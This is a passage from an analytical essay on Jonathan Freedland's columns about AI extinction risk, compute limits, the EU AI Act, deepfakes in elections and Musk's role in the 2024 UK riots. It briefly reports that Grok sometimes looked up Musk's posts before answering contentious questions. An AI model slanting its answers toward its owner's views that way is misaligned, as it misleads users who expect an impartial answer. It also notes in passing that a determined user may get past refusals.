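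The precedents refute the claim that restraint is impossible, but they don't show that governments will restrain AI, or do so soon enough.

### The six proposals

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had suggested no new legislation and no projects to shut down. Freedland does at least propose a pause, limits on compute and training data, the withholding of dangerous knowledge, openness from the companies, and a rule that bots must reveal themselves. He gives each proposal only a few words and doesn't say who would enforce them.

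Most of these remedies would give governments more power over AI, which some people regard as the greater danger. In *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, a response to Harari published by Econlib, Pierre Lemieux argued that a state in control of AI might end up "unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals". Freedland's own example of Putin gives this objection some force, since Putin's government would be among those controlling AI.

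Under a pause, companies would temporarily stop training their most powerful models, as the signatories of the pause letter had asked. Whoever stops first may lose ground to those who continue. A less obvious difficulty is deciding when to start again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys arms and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and finds none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly deal with how a single state may leave. Fixing the length of a pause would settle when to resume, but six months could pass without anyone learning how to make AI safe.

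No government imposed the halt that the letter requested, but support for stricter measures has since grown in the British parliament. In December 2024, the campaign group ControlAI began seeking parliamentarians' signatures for a statement that recognises the risk of extinction from AI, treats superintelligence as a threat to national security and calls for binding regulation. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) reports that the statement had 125 signatories from different parties by September 2026, and that more than 30 Canadian MPs and senators backed a prohibition. ControlAI's own account in the same magazine, *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), adds that the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence that January, which covered whether to seek an international moratorium. The signatories are still fewer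 than a tenth of the members of the two houses, and the statement does not bind the government.

Many proposals for limiting compute treat chips as the equivalent of uranium, because governments can count chips and find data centres much more easily than they can inspect software. Baker thinks inspectors could use mechanisms built into the chips to check what companies had trained on them. He argues that, with enough preparation, this would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. For instance, nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear power facilities were, and the superpowers even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

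The preparation required is substantial, however. Engineers would have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing trade secrets, and governments would need to set up at least a partial inspection system in advance. Hatz also notes two ways chips differ from uranium: they aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and a thief can copy a finished model without owning the chips that trained it. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so any fixed limit would become less strict over time.

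The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties based on the compute used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A developer that crosses the threshold may continue training but has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Under the Act as adopted, these duties applied from August 2025, and the Commission could fine companies for breaches from August 2026. Freedland had asked for a restriction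 on how much compute companies could use, which the Act does not impose.

Freedland wants governments to limit how much data companies can feed to AI, partly because companies had taken people's work without regard to who owned it. That is a good reason to make them pay for the work, but it has little to do with the risk of extinction, since a company could license every book it used and still build something dangerous. A cap on volume would also be hard to police, because anyone can copy data without leaving much trace. The EU's AI Act has no such cap, but it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with copyright law.

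Developers can remove material about biological and nuclear weapons from the training data, or they can train the model to refuse questions about it and block any answers that get through. Only the first method limits the knowledge in the model. Refusals leave that knowledge in place, and a determined user may find a way to reach it. But removing biology also removes much of what makes AI useful in medicine, and Freedland celebrates an antibiotic that scientists had just discovered with AI's help. A model that can search the web may also look up what its developers left out.

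Companies have relied heavily on refusals and blocking. Anthropic, for example, added stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ControlAI's article recounts how Anthropic later went further and withheld an entire model from public release: Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system. This resembles Harari's 2023 proposal to ban the release of powerful new tools until they were safe, while allowing research to continue. But Harari wanted governments to impose the ban, whereas Anthropic made the decision itself.

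Outsiders can't judge an AI system's risks if its makers withhold the evidence. But companies have trade secrets to protect, and publishing some details could help attackers. The same conflict weakened the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no formal inspections. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed verification method because it might expose proprietary information. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the treaty until defectors exposed it.

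The AI Act requires companies to give regulators technical documentation about general-purpose models. Some of the most detailed disclosures remain voluntary, including the risk report that Anthropic let METR review. American policy moved away from regulation in 2025. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a hostile account, describes a January order removing barriers to AI development and a December order that tried to stop states from regulating AI, which Congress had declined to prohibit. It adds that the president's approach has since changed somewhat.

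Harari said that the first regulation he would suggest is a requirement that bots identify themselves, because democracy is a conversation and people can't hold one if they don't know whether they are talking to a machine. This is also the easiest of the six measures to adopt, since a country that requires it alone gives up very little. The AI Act obliges providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Reputable companies can comply easily, but someone running thousands of fake voters has a strong incentive not to.

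## Later columns on Elon Musk, online lies and control of technology

Besides killer robots, Freedland's May 2023 column describes a subtler danger, in which AI steadily destroys "what we think of as truth and facts". As an example, he writes that American shares "plunged" a few days earlier, on Monday 22 May, when an AI-generated fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online.

The word "plunged" is much too strong. The Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by about 80 points that morning, roughly a quarter of 1%, and recovered within about seven minutes of starting to fall. The local fire department soon confirmed that there had been no explosion. A fake might do more damage if it showed something harder to check than a fire at one of the world's most closely watched buildings, especially as some trading programs react to news before anyone can verify it.

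Several of the Twitter accounts that shared the image had blue ticks, including one that posed as a Bloomberg News feed. Twitter had once reserved ticks for accounts whose identity it had checked, but Elon Musk, who bought the company in October 2022, was by then selling them. Fabricating the image, spreading it and selling the badge that made it look reliable are separate problems with different remedies. Freedland's 2023 column deals only with fabrication, and it mentions Musk as a signatory of the pause letter.

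Freedland adds Harari's warning that people may wage "entire wars" over illusions they believe in. In Harari's Economist essay, that sentence follows a passage on a much older fear of illusion, found in Plato's cave and in maya, the Hindu and Buddhist idea of a world of illusion. It describes delusions that people have always produced for themselves. The phrase about fears "created and nurtured by machines" is Freedland's own. He isn't misrepresenting Harari, who goes on to warn that AI could trap people behind a curtain of illusions. But if people fought over illusions long before anyone could fake a photograph, better fakes may not be the main cause of such wars.

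Freedland had already explored the destruction of truth in his fiction. In his 2019 thriller *To Kill the Truth*, historians and Holocaust survivors die mysteriously and libraries burn because someone wants to erase the evidence of great historical crimes. Adding false records through deepfakes (images, recordings or videos made or altered by AI to show something that did not happen) could have a similar effect to destroying genuine ones, because a genuine record is of little use to people who can't tell it from a fake.

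### What deepfakes have done to elections

Freedland returned to the subject in early 2024 as host of the Guardian's American politics podcast. That January, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary easily, even though supporters had to write in his name. *Can US Congress control the abuse of AI in the 2024 election?* recounts that the US government outlawed robocalls with AI-generated voices a couple of weeks after the call, and that experts expected a year of unprecedented election disinformation.

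The wave of deepfakes that experts feared did not arrive that year. After Britain's general election in July, Politics Unpacked's *The Deepfake Election That Wasn't* called fears about deepfakes "largely unfounded". The episode also included a debate about whether the king should speak out about that summer's riots, which a lie in plain text had helped to start.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in Wired magazine's database of political AI content from that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from their government. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar material would often have cost a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using actors or ordinary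 editing software. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. They concluded that misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on how cheaply anyone can supply it.

This is good evidence that AI did not transform the 2024 elections, though a database like Wired's can include only the fakes that somebody noticed. The evidence also reflects the technology of 2024. The American Prospect's *American Politics Is Already Inundated With AI Deepfakes. It’s Only Getting Worse* warned that "these aren't your 2024 deepfakes", and that people would use newer tools to weaken voters' confidence in elections.

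Politicians also use AI fakes that deceive nobody. In October 2025, as The Guardian's *Politics Weekly America* recounts, Donald Trump denied wanting to be a king and posted an AI-generated video of himself dressed as one, dropping excrement on protesters from a fighter jet. On 1 May 2026, Freedland hosted an episode about people who dismissed a real event as fake. After a man tried to attack the White House correspondents' dinner, conspiracy theories spread online that the assassination attempt had been staged. The podcast's description does not attribute these theories to AI, but convincing fakes give people one more excuse to dismiss real events, and counts of deepfakes can't measure that harm.

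### Musk and the riots of 2024

Freedland's August 2024 column is about Musk's social media platform X, formerly Twitter, and does not discuss AI. On 29 July, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. The next evening, a crowd attacked the town's mosque. Over the following week, rioters fought the police in towns and cities across the country, and some tried to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers. Freedland put much of the blame for the riots on Musk.

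His account begins with people online giving the attacker an invented Muslim name within hours of the killings and falsely describing him as an asylum seeker who had come to Britain by boat. He was born in Cardiff to parents from Rwanda.

A lie from an obscure account usually goes nowhere, so Freedland turns next to the super-sharers, whose large followings give a false claim a mass audience. Prospect's *Elon Musk's misinformation machine made the horrors of Southport much worse* separates people who invent stories outright, who are often impossible to trace, from better-known people who "merely insinuate". It names Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist with 800,000 followers on X, who discussed the stabbings in the context of Muslim violence, and Laurence Fox, a former television presenter with half a million followers, who called for Britain to "permanently remove Islam".

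Musk had let some of these people back on the platform. Twitter banned Robinson in 2018, and X readmitted him in 2023, along with many other accounts that the previous management had removed.

On 4 August Musk himself commented on footage of the disorder that "civil war is inevitable". A few days later he shared a fake newspaper headline about sending rioters to camps in the Falkland Islands, then deleted it after nearly two million views. Anyone with basic editing software could have made the headline, and it spread so far because Musk shared it.

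Freedland compares the Southport lie to the medieval blood libel, the accusation that Jews murdered Christian children for their rituals. That story took shape in England after a boy named William was found dead near Norwich in 1144. In both cases people blamed a religious minority, without evidence, for the real death of a child and used the accusation to justify violence. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that such a lie can last for centuries without an algorithm, though X added speed and reach. More encouragingly, the British authorities in 2024 denied the rumour and prosecuted the rioters, whereas Henry III accepted the accusation after a boy died in Lincoln in 1255 and had 19 Jews executed.

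It is hard to say how much of the violence X caused. Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation, counted at least 27 million impressions within about a day for posts that claimed or speculated that the attacker was Muslim, a migrant or foreign. An impression means only that a post appeared on someone's screen. Much of the worst rioting came after 1 August, when a judge allowed the press to name the attacker, so the truth was publicly available by then. Many rioters were angry about immigration in general, and people also organised through other services, such as Telegram. The false claim probably helped to start the riots, and X probably made them larger, but there might still have been riots without Musk.

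### Freedland's remedies for online lies

Freedland proposes that people leave X together, that schools teach children to spot lies, and that governments strengthen the law, fine company directors and reach an international agreement.

Leaving X is a collective action problem, like the one in his AI column. A journalist or politician who leaves alone loses an audience but has little effect on the platform, so it makes sense to leave only if others do too. Some have left, including the Guardian, which stopped posting from its official accounts in November 2024. By February 2026, the page for an episode of Freedland's other podcast, Unholy Media's *Trump on the Brink of War and Work in the AI Age* (2026), listed Instagram and Bluesky accounts for him but no X account, although it listed one for his co-host. People who leave no longer lend X their reputation, but fewer people remain there to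 correct rumours.

Teaching children is the least controversial of his ideas but also the slowest. Most of those charged after the riots were adults, so a better school curriculum would have come too late for them.

Lawmakers who wanted a stronger law would have to decide what it should forbid. Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but its main duties on illegal content did not take effect until March 2025, so the regulator could not use them during the riots. The Act lets the regulator fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It does not generally require platforms to remove a statement that adults can see merely because it is false. It is a crime to send a message one knows is false in order to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm, but this offence doesn't cover people who believe what they repeat, and it is hard to apply to people who only insinuate.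 A law broad enough to cover Prospect's insinuating commentators could also cover someone who speculates in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

Malik (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, raised a related objection eight months before the riots. He accepted that disinformation was a problem, but pointed out that attempts to regulate it often give technology companies even greater powers "to police the public". If Freedland thinks Musk can't be trusted to run X, he should hesitate before requiring Musk to decide which posts are true. Rules about a platform's design avoid some of this difficulty. For example, a regulator could stop a company from selling badges that look like proof of identity without judging what users say.

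Fining directors personally would at least penalise the people who make the decisions, though a fine would have to be enormous to trouble Musk, the richest man in the world. The American government has moved further away from international agreement. When the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its blue ticks misled users, senior American officials denounced it as an attack on American companies.

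### Owners as the danger

In May 2023, Freedland cites Musk's signature on the pause letter as part of his evidence that informed people are afraid of AI. In August 2024, Freedland presents Musk as responsible for a different danger. The two positions are consistent. But Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after the letter urging others to stop. Readers of the May column might reasonably have given his signature less weight had they known he would do this.

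Malik wrote about the question of ownership before Freedland did, in a November 2023 column that followed OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman and his return within days. OpenAI began as a charity and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, which eventually drew more than $11 billion from Microsoft. The charity's board kept formal control throughout, but it could not uphold its most important decision, Altman's dismissal, once staff and investors objected.

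Malik concludes that a few people already exercise power "to the detriment of the majority", and that technology helps them to consolidate it. He thinks it suits them to portray social problems as technological ones, and current problems as future ones. Malik returned to the theme in March 2024, during Musk's legal dispute with OpenAI. The Observer headlined that piece with the charge that tech giants were "inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny".

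He also asks whose values an aligned AI would follow. Algorithms discriminate against minorities, he writes, precisely because they are aligned with human values, having learned from data full of human prejudice. Developers would answer that alignment means following the values people endorse on reflection, not copying everything they do, but that still leaves open who decides. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok, xAI's chatbot, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering contentious questions, and xAI changed Grok's instructions. Grok is also built into X, so Musk controls a system that can fabricate material, the platform that spreads it and the rules for both.

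Malik is persuasive about owners' power, but he is wrong to treat it as a reason to dismiss "fantasy fears of extinction". If AI acting by itself is a real danger, concentrated control makes it worse, because an owner whom nobody can overrule can't be made to slow down.

Freedland has discussed technology owners several times on his podcast, The Guardian's *Politics Weekly America*, where he mostly asks the questions. On 25 October 2024, he asked the reporter Rachel Leingang why Musk was spending millions to help elect Trump, and what Musk stood to lose if Kamala Harris won. The 10 January 2025 episode was about Silicon Valley's leaders, who, in the words of its title, "bend the knee to Trump". Meta was dropping its third-party fact-checkers, and most of the big companies were giving $1 million each to Trump's inauguration fund. According to the episode's description, Jeff Bezos, who owns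 the Washington Post, "spiked" a cartoon that mocked him, although the paper's opinion editor said that he, not Bezos, had made the decision.

By 7 February 2025 Musk owned a platform and was also helping to run the US government. Freedland asked the Democratic senator Andy Kim how anyone could stop Trump and Musk, his unelected ally, who was trying to dismantle much of the federal bureaucracy. On 2 April 2026 Freedland discussed the results with Sasha Abramsky, who had written a book about them. Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had by then "fizzled out", and Freedland asked whether it had saved any money, what had happened to the people who lost their jobs, and whether Americans would trust their government again.
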